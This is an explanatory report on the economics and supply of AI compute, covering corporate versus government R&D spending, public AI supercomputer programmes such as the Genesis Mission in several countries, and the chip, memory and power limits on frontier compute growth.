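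Much of the government's R&D, like that of companies, is development rather than basic science. The Department of Defense accounted for $97.9 billion of federal R&D in 2024, just over half of the total, and most of its work is development. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* implies a defence figure of about $91.9 billion for 2025. The department budgeted $2.47 billion for basic research that year, under 3% of that figure.

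Without defence, the federal total for 2025 falls to about $100 billion. The four companies other than Amazon spent nearly twice that. However, federal statistics define defence research narrowly, leaving out work on systems close to full use. Congress gave the Department of Defense $152.3 billion for research, development, testing and evaluation in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Using this figure instead would raise the federal total for that year from $194 billion to about $249 billion. The wider measure is arguably fairer to compare with company accounts, because companies also count work on existing products as R&D.

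The federal figure can range from $100 billion to $249 billion, depending on the definitions used. Someone could therefore choose a defensible pair of numbers to argue either that the companies are far ahead or that they are well behind.

### Have companies overtaken the state in science?

The case that companies have overtaken government in funding science rests on size and growth. Alphabet spends more on R&D than the whole budget of the NIH, the largest of the civilian science agencies. Google's research spending grew 3.7-fold while the four science agencies' budgets grew 1.4-fold, and neither Amazon's cloud business nor the depreciation rules can explain a gap that wide. Some of the work companies do is also clearly science. For example, two Google DeepMind researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

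American companies as a whole have funded more R&D than the federal government since around 1980. By that measure, they overtook the state in science decades ago, but few people concluded at the time that public science had become secondary. Corporate research spending is now more concentrated, and a handful of companies have research budgets as large as a superpower's.

What the money buys suggests that companies have overtaken the state only in a particular kind of development. Meta's Reality Labs lost $19.2 billion in 2025 on consumer virtual-reality headsets, smart glasses and their software. That is more than the NSF and the Office of Science received together. NASA had $2.7 billion for planetary science and $2.2 billion for studying the Earth, and none of the five companies has a comparable programme in either field. If the NIH closed, the companies' R&D would replace very little of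 its work.

Some companies' spending on AI research is comparable to the budgets of entire government science agencies. Alphabet runs some of its AI research, including the development of its most advanced models, outside its business divisions. Its accounts don't report that research separately, but it is the main part of a group of shared activities that lost $16.8 billion in 2025, up from $10.5 billion in 2024. The NSF and the Office of Science, which support work from mathematics to particle physics, had a combined budget of $17.3 billion. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2025, excluding researchers' pay, was about $9 billion, roughly equal to the whole NSF budget.

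Under any of these definitions, the companies far outspend civilian public research in AI. They don't do so across science as a whole, and the $294 billion isn't evidence that they do.

The federal total is also a poor guide to what the government could spend on AI compute, because Congress has already assigned nearly all of it to missions such as weapons, medicine and space. Matching Alphabet's spending on shared AI activities from existing civilian science money would take almost all the funding of the NSF and the Office of Science. A public programme on that scale would need new money. So far Congress has made only small changes in that direction. The Office of Science's total rose 1.9% in 2026, and its programme for advanced scientific computing had the largest percentage increase, 7.7%.

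## How much AI computing do public programmes have?

The world's largest AI computers used to belong to governments. In June 2019 the largest was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with about 28,000 chips. Frontier, also at Oak Ridge, led in June 2023, but a Meta machine had overtaken it a year later. By March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, xAI's Colossus was first with 200,000 chips. The largest public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of Colossus's performance. El Capitan and Frontier cost about $600 million each, less than a tenth as much as Colossus.

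### Measuring the public share

To find the machines, the researchers searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", first in 12-day windows from 2019 to early 2025 and then country by country. A language model extracted names and chip counts from the results, and the researchers checked each candidate by hand. They also used company announcements and the TOP500, a ranking of supercomputers that owners enter voluntarily. A system counted if it stood on one campus, used chips suited to AI training, and had at least 1% of the leading machine's performance when it started running. They found 501 systems from 2019 onwards and 225 older ones.

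The study calls a machine private if a company owns it, public if a government or university does, and mixed if it has owners of both kinds or if a government paid for more than a quarter of a private project. The public share of total performance fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025, while the private share doubled to about 80%. Mixed projects made up the rest.

The study's growth rates of 2.7-fold and 1.9-fold a year cover only the leading machines. Epoch AI reports that the total capacity of all machines grew 2.7-fold a year for companies and 1.8-fold for the public sector. At these rates, the ratio of private to public capacity grows by 50% a year. If that continued after March 2025, the public share of the two sectors' combined capacity would fall from about 16% to 8 or 9% by the end of 2026.

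Even the 15% is probably much too high as a global estimate. The database covers only 10% to 20% of AI supercomputer capacity, and it probably misses a larger share of private capacity than of public capacity. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, while governments usually announce what they build.

A rough calculation shows how much the missing machines could lower the public share. The American machines in the database added up to 850,000 H100-equivalents, about three quarters of the total. That puts the total at about 1.1 million and the public part at about 170,000. If the database included every public machine but only 10% to 20% of all capacity, the true public share would be between 1.5% and 3%. If it included only half of public capacity, the share would be between 3% and 6%.

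Chip sales also suggest a low public share. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Governments share the other 29% with Chinese companies, xAI, smaller cloud firms and many minor buyers. These figures are based mainly on manufacturers' sales, so they aren't biased towards owners who publicise their machines. They can't give an exact public share, however, because Epoch AI can't break down its "Other" category, which contains a significant minority of the chips.

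### The Genesis Mission

The main American public programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The department is connecting its laboratories' supercomputers, data and scientific instruments into a single platform, and companies are supplying it with new machines.

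The first of these, Lux, went live at Oak Ridge in November 2026, as Amir reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). It has roughly 10,000 AMD chips, equivalent to about 25,000 H100s at AMD's published speeds. Lux ranked 14th on that month's TOP500, but the ranking is a poor guide to AI capacity because it measures how fast a machine solves equations with 64-bit numbers, which are far more precise than AI needs. Companies also have little reason to interrupt their work to take part. Roach reported in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) that Lux is one of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the department. The other, Discovery, is due at Oak Ridge in 2028.

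Nvidia and Oracle are partners in two more systems, Equinox and Solstice, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Equinox is to have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Solstice 100,000. Argonne promised Equinox for 2026 in its original announcement, *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*, but its later page, *Next-Generation AI Systems*, describes both machines as still "in the planning stages". Since Lux was the first Genesis machine to go live, Equinox was evidently not running by late November 2026.

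Solstice would be by far the largest AI machine at any of the department's laboratories. In Epoch AI's database, a Blackwell chip counts as 2.3 to 2.5 H100s, depending on the version, so Solstice would have 230,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents. That is about a sixth of the 1.4 million planned for Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, according to the same database.

The difference in electrical power is similar. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* describes Solstice as a 200-megawatt system. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing equipment at Colossus 2 already had 946 megawatts, nearly five times as much. In March 2025, El Capitan had 22% of the performance of the first Colossus, so Solstice would leave the government slightly further behind than it was then, even if Colossus 2 never grew beyond its planned size.

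Tom's Hardware also gives the combined speed of Equinox and Solstice as up to 2,200 exaflops, or 2,200 × 10^18 operations a second. That is 20 × 10^15 per chip, about four times the 8-bit speed used to convert these chips to H100-equivalents, so the figure probably assumes less precise 4-bit arithmetic. El Capitan's TOP500 score is about 1.8 exaflops, measured with 64-bit numbers. Solstice would have only five or six times El Capitan's capacity for AI, although comparing the two exaflop figures would make the new machines look over a thousand times as powerful.

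### New money and old money

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July 2026 that the government was making more than $5 billion in commitments to expand the Genesis Mission (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). Not all of that money will go on compute, but even the full amount would be about half of what Anthropic's compute cost in the third quarter of 2026.

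In December 2025 the department announced $320 million for AI projects, mostly at its own laboratories (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, 2025). Some of this money was not new. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, points out that it included $79 million for SciDAC, a long-running scientific computing programme, and $16 million for an existing fusion experiment.

In March 2026 the department offered another $293 million for research. Lockwood understands that it took this money from its own offices' research budgets, relabelled it, and invited the same offices to compete for it. Zhang notes that Darío Gil, who runs the mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds. The evidence of relabelling is stronger for the $320 million, which contained identifiable older programmes, than for the $293 million, where it comes from Lockwood's account.

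The $293 million was for research teams, not large machines. The Department of Energy offered small teams $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months and larger ones $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* By October 2026 the Genesis Mission had 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026).

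In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil said that Congress must provide more money for research and pass a law to make the mission permanent. He has also pointed to a gap in the government's AI supercomputing capacity, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*.

### Who owns the machines?

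Oak Ridge is leasing Lux instead of buying it. The laboratory operates the machine and provides the building, power and cooling, as Gina Tourassi, its head of computing, explained in GovCIO's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright has made this a general principle, saying in May 2026 that "the government is not going to design the new biggest machines" or build them.

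It is less clear how much of Solstice public scientists will be able to use. Argonne National Laboratory describes a model of "shared investments and shared computing power", which suggests that scientists may not have all 100,000 chips to themselves. Lockwood wrote that it was unclear who was paying for the machine or where it would stand. Argonne has since said that it will be on the laboratory's campus, but hasn't explained how the partners will divide the cost.

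The published shares are based on who owns the compute, so when governments lease it, the public share can fall even as government scientists gain access to more.

Companies contribute to Genesis in smaller ways too. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the partners. The agreements are memorandums of understanding, and the announcement gives no amount of compute for them. Microsoft has offered $60 million, including $40 million in computing credits over three years. In Epoch AI's model of a data centre, an H100-equivalent costs its owner roughly $9,500 a year. At that price, Microsoft's credits would cover about 1,400 H100-equivalents for three years, or fewer at commercial rents.

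University researchers have a separate programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, but Congress has not provided funding on that scale. Since January 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF) has run NAIRR as a pilot that combines time on existing public machines with donations from companies. The pilot began with computing power equivalent to roughly 5,000 H100s. In 2025 the NSF began looking for an organisation to run a permanent operations centre, with a budget of up to $35 million over five years. That budget would pay for staff and coordination, but not for a large new computer.

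### Europe and Britain

Europe's largest public AI machine is JUPITER, at a research centre in Jülich, Germany, with about 24,000 chips, each roughly equal to an H100. EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing body, is adding others. In September 2026 it chose Bull, a computer maker that France had recently renationalised, to lead a €387 million contract for LUMI-AI (Kelly, 2026). LUMI-AI will use AMD chips and is due in Finland in 2027 (Lilly, 2026).

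The EU's plan for AI "gigafactories" is more ambitious. In 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund to support up to five sites with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Investors had submitted 76 proposals by June of that year. In January 2026 EU governments changed EuroHPC's rules so that it could support the sites. Private investors are supposed to pay most of the cost.

If all five sites used Blackwell chips, they would have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in total, slightly less than the planned size of Colossus 2. Newer chips would give them much more. The fund, about $23 billion, would cover only three fifths of the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates it costs to build a one-gigawatt data centre.

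Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, estimates that the continent has only about 5% of the world's AI compute, public and private sites combined.

Britain's AI Research Resource is smaller. Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 chips, each roughly equal to an H100. In January 2026 the government announced £36 million to make the resource's Cambridge site six times as powerful. It aims to expand the whole resource 20-fold by 2030. Twenty machines the size of Isambard-AI would have about 109,000 H100-equivalents, less than half the planned capacity of Solstice.

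### Japan, India and the Gulf

Japan used to be one of the leading countries in public supercomputing, but its main public AI machine, ABCI 3.0, has only 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips. The economy ministry has also subsidised chips for companies such as SoftBank and Sakura Internet, which sell access to the chips.

India relies even more on companies. In 2024 its government approved about $1.2 billion over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, which covers much more than hardware. Private cloud firms own the mission's chips, which numbered more than 38,000 by 2025, and the state subsidises the hourly price for researchers and start-ups. Epoch AI's list of 2025 plans includes a single private project that could be far larger, a one-gigawatt site for the conglomerate Reliance Industries with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

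The Gulf states have the largest state-backed plans outside the United States and China. Abu Dhabi's G42, a company with close ties to the emirate's rulers, is building a campus of up to five gigawatts. One gigawatt is for Stargate UAE, which OpenAI will use. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that Stargate UAE will have 2.5 million H100-equivalents by 2029. HUMAIN, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, planned to build up to 500 megawatts by 2030, starting with 18,000 chips.

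The finished campuses would be much larger than any publicly owned research computer today, but their purpose is mainly commercial. American companies are expected to be major users of the Abu Dhabi campus, so the UAE could host a great deal of compute without controlling how most of it is used. The plans also depend on American export licences. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that the United States could withhold chips if foreign projects threatened its lead.

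### China

In China, the distinction between public and private is unclear. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are private companies, but the state has great influence over them. China Mobile and China Telecom, which run large AI data centres, are state-controlled companies, so their clusters could count as either private or public. City and provincial governments have also paid for computing centres that use Huawei's chips.

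Europe 2031 estimates that China has about 5% of the world's AI compute measured in H100-equivalents, but 11.5% measured in gigawatts, because Chinese chips do less work for the same electricity. H100-equivalents are better for comparing computing power. By that measure, even if every chip in China counted as public and governments elsewhere owned as much as 6% of the world's compute, private companies outside China would still own almost 90%.

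China's large sites are also well behind the American frontier. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 has reached its planned size, Horinger has about 100,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as El Capitan but less than half as many as Solstice would have.

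China is mainly short of chips, since it has plenty of energy but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Government policy can make the shortage worse. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips, which excludes more powerful foreign ones. More public money alone would therefore not quickly give China a data centre comparable to Colossus 2.

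### What public machines are for

Whether it matters that governments are behind depends on what they use their computers for. The United States uses El Capitan mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, which it has not tested with a full explosion since 1992. These simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, and a larger private machine in Memphis does not make them less accurate. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is in charge of the warheads, is still buying its own computers and has announced two Nvidia-based machines, Mission and Vision, for Los Alamos National Laboratory (NNSA, 2026).

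The growth of commercial AI could still harm this work indirectly. Chipmakers design for their largest customers, who have little use for 64-bit calculations. Nvidia's B300 is many times slower at these calculations than its predecessor, the B200. Government laboratories still have some choice, since AMD's MI430X, the chip for Discovery and LUMI-AI, keeps strong 64-bit performance.

A machine's size matters more for open research than its rank. The table shows how long each machine would take to repeat Grok 4's training run (about 5 × 10^26 FLOP) if it did nothing else and ran at a third of its peak 8-bit speed.

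| Machine | Status in late 2026 | H100-equivalents | Time to repeat Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (private) | Running; planned full size shown | 1.4 million | 6 days |
| Solstice | Planned | 230,000–250,000 | 5 weeks |
| El Capitan | Running | About 44,000 | 6.5 months |
| Lux | Running | About 25,000 | 1 year |
| JUPITER | Running | About 24,000 | 1 year |
| Isambard-AI | Running | About 5,400 | 4.4 years |

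No laboratory would give a machine to one team for that long, and Argonne expects thousands of researchers to use Equinox and Solstice. But 1% of Solstice for a year would provide about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. A university group with that allocation could do a lot of useful science, including building and studying quite large models. Even with a somewhat larger public computer, it couldn't study how the newest commercial models behave unless a company gave it access.

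Researchers could also rent compute. CSIS's *The Genesis Mission* argues that the private building boom can supply much of what American scientists need. But renting more than a few thousand chips even briefly can cost more than academics can afford, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. That study also cites an estimate that universities' share of large machine learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. A subsidy like India's lowers the price researchers pay without requiring the government to own the hardware.

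Governments also want to know what the most advanced systems can do, which public laboratories once learned by running the largest computers themselves. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests requiring companies to report the performance of their largest machines and the total extent of their infrastructure. This would cost far less than matching the companies' capacity, and it would reveal more about what they are building.

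Falling behind does the most damage to the goal of national independence. Europe 2031 argues that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's AI compute. In the paper's main forecast, Europe's capacity grows from 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, but its share remains only slightly above 5%. Europe would therefore gain hardly any bargaining power, and most of its chips would probably still come from American companies.

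## How fast is frontier compute growing, and can supply keep up?

Europe's share hardly changes in that forecast because the rest of the world adds AI compute at a similar pace. Epoch AI's published growth rates for the frontier range from 2.3-fold to fivefold a year, mainly because they measure different things.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP in the largest language-model training runs | 5-fold | Since 2020 |
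| OpenAI's computing capacity | About 4-fold | 2023 to 2025 |
| OpenAI's data-centre power | About 3-fold | 2023 to 2025 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | 2023 to late 2026 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold | Up to 2026 |
| Computing power of the largest single site | 3.3-fold | Since August 2024 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
| Electrical power of the largest single site | 2.3-fold | Since mid-2024 |

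The 90% range for growth in the compute used for training runs is four- to sixfold, but the trend since early 2025 is hard to check because developers have disclosed so little about their models.

OpenAI's figures are firmer because the company disclosed its data-centre power, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Its computing capacity grew faster than its power because Nvidia's newer GB200 chips do more computing per megawatt. A megawatt runs about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 1,210 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million.

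That conversion assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also estimates OpenAI's capacity by dividing the company's reported spending by rental prices. The two methods agree closely for the end of 2025, but for the end of 2024 the first gives 384,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 506,000. OpenAI's capacity therefore grew 4.5-fold in 2025 by the first method and 3.2-fold by the second.

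Anthropic's compute bill rose from $433 million in 2023 to $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, and it spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion in 2025 and has committed about $50 billion for 2026. Chip rental prices rose in 2026, so some of the latest increase in spending may reflect higher prices rather than extra capacity.

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips, Rubin. The world's total stock of this computing power tripled in 2025, growing slightly faster than sales because there were so few older chips. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will slow towards that rate.

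### Can two companies use most of the world's compute?

The leading developers are growing faster than the industry that supplies them, which can't continue indefinitely. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, analysed the consequences in May 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the AI compute running at the end of 2025. OpenAI had been quadrupling its capacity each year, while the world's stock tripled. If the two companies start at 20% and both rates continue, their share grows by a third every year:

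share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

The two companies' share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in just under five. By then little compute is left to take over from other users, so the companies' compute can grow only about as fast as world production.

To keep quadrupling after that, they would need the whole industry's compute to quadruple every year. Josh You writes that capital spending on AI would have to more than double annually, even with cheaper chips. If price-performance improved 1.3-fold a year, spending would have to grow about 3.1-fold. Starting from his rough figure of $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $3.1 trillion in 2028 and $9.5 trillion in 2029, about 9% of the world's current output. He thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. Even without that acceleration, he doesn't expect progress to stop, since companies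 could still train new models on a more slowly growing stock of compute.

### How sensitive is the five-year figure?

Epoch AI's later estimates support the starting share. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic's 1.19 million together make up 18% of the world's running compute if the total was 16 million, or 24% if it was 12 million. OpenAI's figure probably leaves out the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could raise that figure by up to a quarter.

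The growth rates matter more than the starting share, as the same formula shows when the inputs change.

| Case | Starting share | Developers' growth ÷ world growth | Years to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Josh You's illustration | 20% | 4 ÷ 3 | 4.8 |
| Smaller starting share | 15% | 4 ÷ 3 | 5.8 |
| World stock grows as fast as recent chip sales | 20% | 4 ÷ 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Developers slow down too | 20% | 3 ÷ 2.5 | 7.6 |
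| All five leading developers | 38% | 4 ÷ 3 | 2.6 |

OpenAI's plans suggest that its computing capacity will grow less than fourfold a year. It expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its power capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year from 2025. Chips are becoming about 1.3 times as efficient each year, so its computing capacity would grow about 3.2-fold a year.

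The case with five developers depends on how Google and Meta divide their chips, which neither company reports in detail. Alphabet's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to the cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half, mostly to serve business customers, and 57% of the rest. On those guesses, DeepMind uses 46% of Google's running compute, with a range of 32% to 67%.

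The evidence for Meta is even weaker. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's frontier laboratory uses 33% to 81% of the company's own chips, based partly on analysts' offhand remarks in a podcast. The rest are mainly used to select the posts and advertisements people see. If both laboratories' shares are at the bottom of their estimated ranges, the five developers had 32% of the world's compute and would reach 80% in 3.2 years. If both are at the top, the developers had 48% and would reach 80% in 1.8 years.

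Google and Meta own about a third of the world's compute, which limits how much OpenAI and Anthropic could acquire. If that share holds, OpenAI and Anthropic can't reach 80% of the total unless they rent at least two fifths of what Google and Meta own. Google already rents chips to Anthropic, but Meta would have to give up machines that support its advertising business. Josh You acknowledges that long-term contracts also tie up much of the remaining compute. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably face steeply rising prices well before they reached 80%, and he thinks their buying is the most likely cause of this year's 30% rise in rental prices.

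### Chips, packaging and memory

Customers already want more compute than they can get, so the world's total can grow faster only if factories and power supplies allow it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an estimate that the capacity to produce tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record capital spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. Usage limits on chatbots are weaker evidence of a shortage. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* explains that a flat monthly fee gives companies a reason to restrict heavy users anyway.

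In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030 if developers were willing to pay for it. That is about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 used. It expected electric power to be the first limit and chip manufacturing the second, ahead of a lack of training data or delays in communication between chips.

An AI chip begins in a fab, a factory that makes circuits on discs of silicon called wafers. A packaging plant then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data quickly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, had enough wafer capacity in 2024, as two million of Nvidia's H100 AI chips would have used only about 5% of its capacity for chips of that generation. Packaging capacity was scarcer, and TSMC planned to expand it from about 14,500 wafers a month to 34,000 during 2024, then by 60%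 a year through 2026.

Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips produced to grow by 30% to 100% a year. The computing power sold has grown 2.5-fold a year, which is consistent with that range because each new generation of chips is also faster. A single supplier can grow much faster for a time. Broadcom shipped about 65% more Google TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the total computing power of the TPUs it shipped doubled. But worldwide sales of computing power have been growing by only about 26% a quarter, so most of that increase came from Google's chips gaining market share.

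TSMC can also shift wafers from phones and other products to AI. Epoch AI calculated that using all of TSMC's advanced capacity for AI chips until 2030 would raise the possible compute about tenfold. After that, growth would require new fabs, which take years to build.

High-bandwidth memory may become scarce sooner. In 2024 manufacturers had already sold nearly all their production until 2026, and forecasts were for output or demand to grow 45% to 60% a year. Much of that year's increase in output came from switching production from ordinary memory, which manufacturers can't do indefinitely. *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a second-hand summary of the analyst Dylan Patel's views, predicts that memory and chip fabrication will be the main limits by 2030.

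Even so, the capacity to run AI agents has grown 4.6-fold in a year, according to an index described in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

### Electric power

AI's electricity use has grown faster than Epoch AI's central projection from 2024. North American AI data centres had about 3 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and Epoch AI projected roughly 30 gigawatts in the United States by 2030. Outside analysts now expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. The world's AI power capacity was already comparable to New York State's peak demand by January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

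The cost of electricity is unlikely to stop companies that can afford the chips. In 2024 Epoch AI calculated that a developer paying for its own gas power plants would add only about 20% to its hardware costs, rising to 40% by 2030. Delays are the larger problem. Gas and solar plants can be ready in under two years, but a new transmission line typically takes about ten. New power stations were waiting an average of five years for a grid connection, and transformers could take two years to arrive.

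Patel is more optimistic about power than about chips, and expects the United States to be able to add 20 gigawatts a year. The country has built this quickly before, adding an average of 25 gigawatts of gas power a year between 2000 and 2010. But if chip sales stay on trend, AI will soon need more than that.

Manufacturers sold about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. At the current growth rate, they would sell roughly 30 million in 2026 and 75 million in 2027. If the chips sold in 2026 were as efficient as the GB200, they would need about 25 gigawatts. If those sold in 2027 were 1.28 times more efficient still, they would need nearly 50 gigawatts, before cooling. Even if a third of the 2027 chips went abroad, American sites would need more than 30 gigawatts for that year's purchases alone. Companies would then have to find power much faster than Patel expects, buy fewer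 chips or use much more efficient ones.

### Construction and local opposition

Companies can build very large sites quickly once they have land, power and permits. Epoch AI (2025) found that a gigawatt-scale data centre can take two years or less to build. Epoch AI measures from when satellite images or local permits show that construction has begun until the site's total power passes one gigawatt. This leaves out much of the time companies spend looking for a site, raising money and arranging a grid connection.

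The largest site may keep that position for longer than its recent predecessors did. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July and no site to overtake it until October 2027. Two sites should reach 3.5 million and 3.7 million by the start of 2028. If the capacity of the largest site had kept doubling every seven months, it would be above 5 million by then. Companies may still announce larger projects, but for now much of the growth is coming from more sites of similar size. Epoch AI expected three others, including OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, to reach about a million H100-equivalents before the end of 2026.

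Spreading a project over several sites also helps companies find power. Epoch AI describes how Anthropic and Fluidstack are using five sites, most with different developers, to obtain 1.43 gigawatts for computing equipment. These developers already had large power connections, permits, equipment and construction teams, all of which are scarce. A single training run can use chips at several sites if the links between them are fast enough. Google reportedly trained Gemini Ultra this way.

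Local opposition can delay a project even when a company has money and a willing power supplier. Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania data centre, but two utilities tried to hold it to 300 megawatts, arguing that the arrangement would let Amazon avoid its share of the grid's costs. Transmission lines also often meet political resistance, and they may cross many communities that get no direct benefit from the data centre. American federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, although a government that wants more data centres could speed them up.

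These delays affect some companies more than others. TechInsights' *Hyperscaler Quarterly Earnings Takeaways Q3 2025* (2025) warned that a lack of power could hold up the hyperscalers' new capacity. The Information, reporting on a panel of executives from smaller cloud firms, instead called capital the primary bottleneck. Smaller firms probably run short of money sooner, while a hyperscaler is more likely to have chips on order but not enough power to run them.

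### The 2024 forecast so far

A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP still looks physically possible by 2030, although it would use a much larger share of the world's compute than today's runs do. Epoch AI's projection started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which used about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, and assumed fourfold annual growth. At that rate, the largest run would have used about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, but Grok 4 used three times as much. The projection reaches 10^27 FLOP at about the end of 2026, and GPT-6 Astra may have used around that amount.

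Chip production is also on course to supply the 2030 run. Epoch AI calculated that the run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could obtain a fifth of the world's supply, the total supply would have to be about 100 million. At the current growth rate, cumulative sales would pass that number in late 2027.

The assumption that training runs will get longer looks less secure. Llama 3.1 took 72 days to train, and Epoch AI expected runs to become three times as long by 2030. It attributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. But Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, cites reports that frontier training runs have settled at around two months. Developers have good reason not to extend them much further, because better methods and chips keep arriving in the meantime. Without the longer training time, the 2030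 run would need about 17 gigawatts instead of 6, and around three times as many chips.

*AI in 2030* nevertheless projects that the largest training run will grow about 1,000-fold by 2030, and that the world's installed computing capacity will grow 2.3-fold a year, or 64-fold over five years. In 2025, a frontier run used about 2.5% of that capacity while it was under way. A run 1,000 times as large and lasting the same time would need 39% of the capacity available in 2030. Even if capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, the run would need 26%.

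No developer controlled that much of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and one that did would have to divert most of it from customers and experiments. Developers already have reasons to use their compute for other things. As Transformer notes, Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller rivals, even though xAI had trained it on more data than any earlier model.

### Do longer lead times slow growth?

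Even if there are enough chips and power, companies may have to wait longer to learn whether each expansion was worth the money. An essay from Epoch AI, based on OpenAI's spending up to mid-2025, argues that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying a new model.

| What the developer needs | Compute investment | Estimated lead time |
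|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The argument also depends on how investors behave. A thousandfold expansion would be ruinous if it didn't pay off, so investors are more likely to fund a smaller one, see how the resulting products sell, and then decide on the next. As lead times grow, they have to wait longer at each stage.

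OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have $1 trillion worth around 2030, but longer lead times will probably delay this until about 2035, according to the essay. The argument applies to a developer's total compute. A developer could keep expanding its largest training runs for another year or two by giving them more of the chips it already has.

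The essay acknowledges several objections. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and better tests of AI could show investors what a model is worth before it goes on sale. A government willing to spend heavily could shorten construction, and AI might eventually do so too. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the essay gives it as a year in one place and eight months in another, with only four months also possible.

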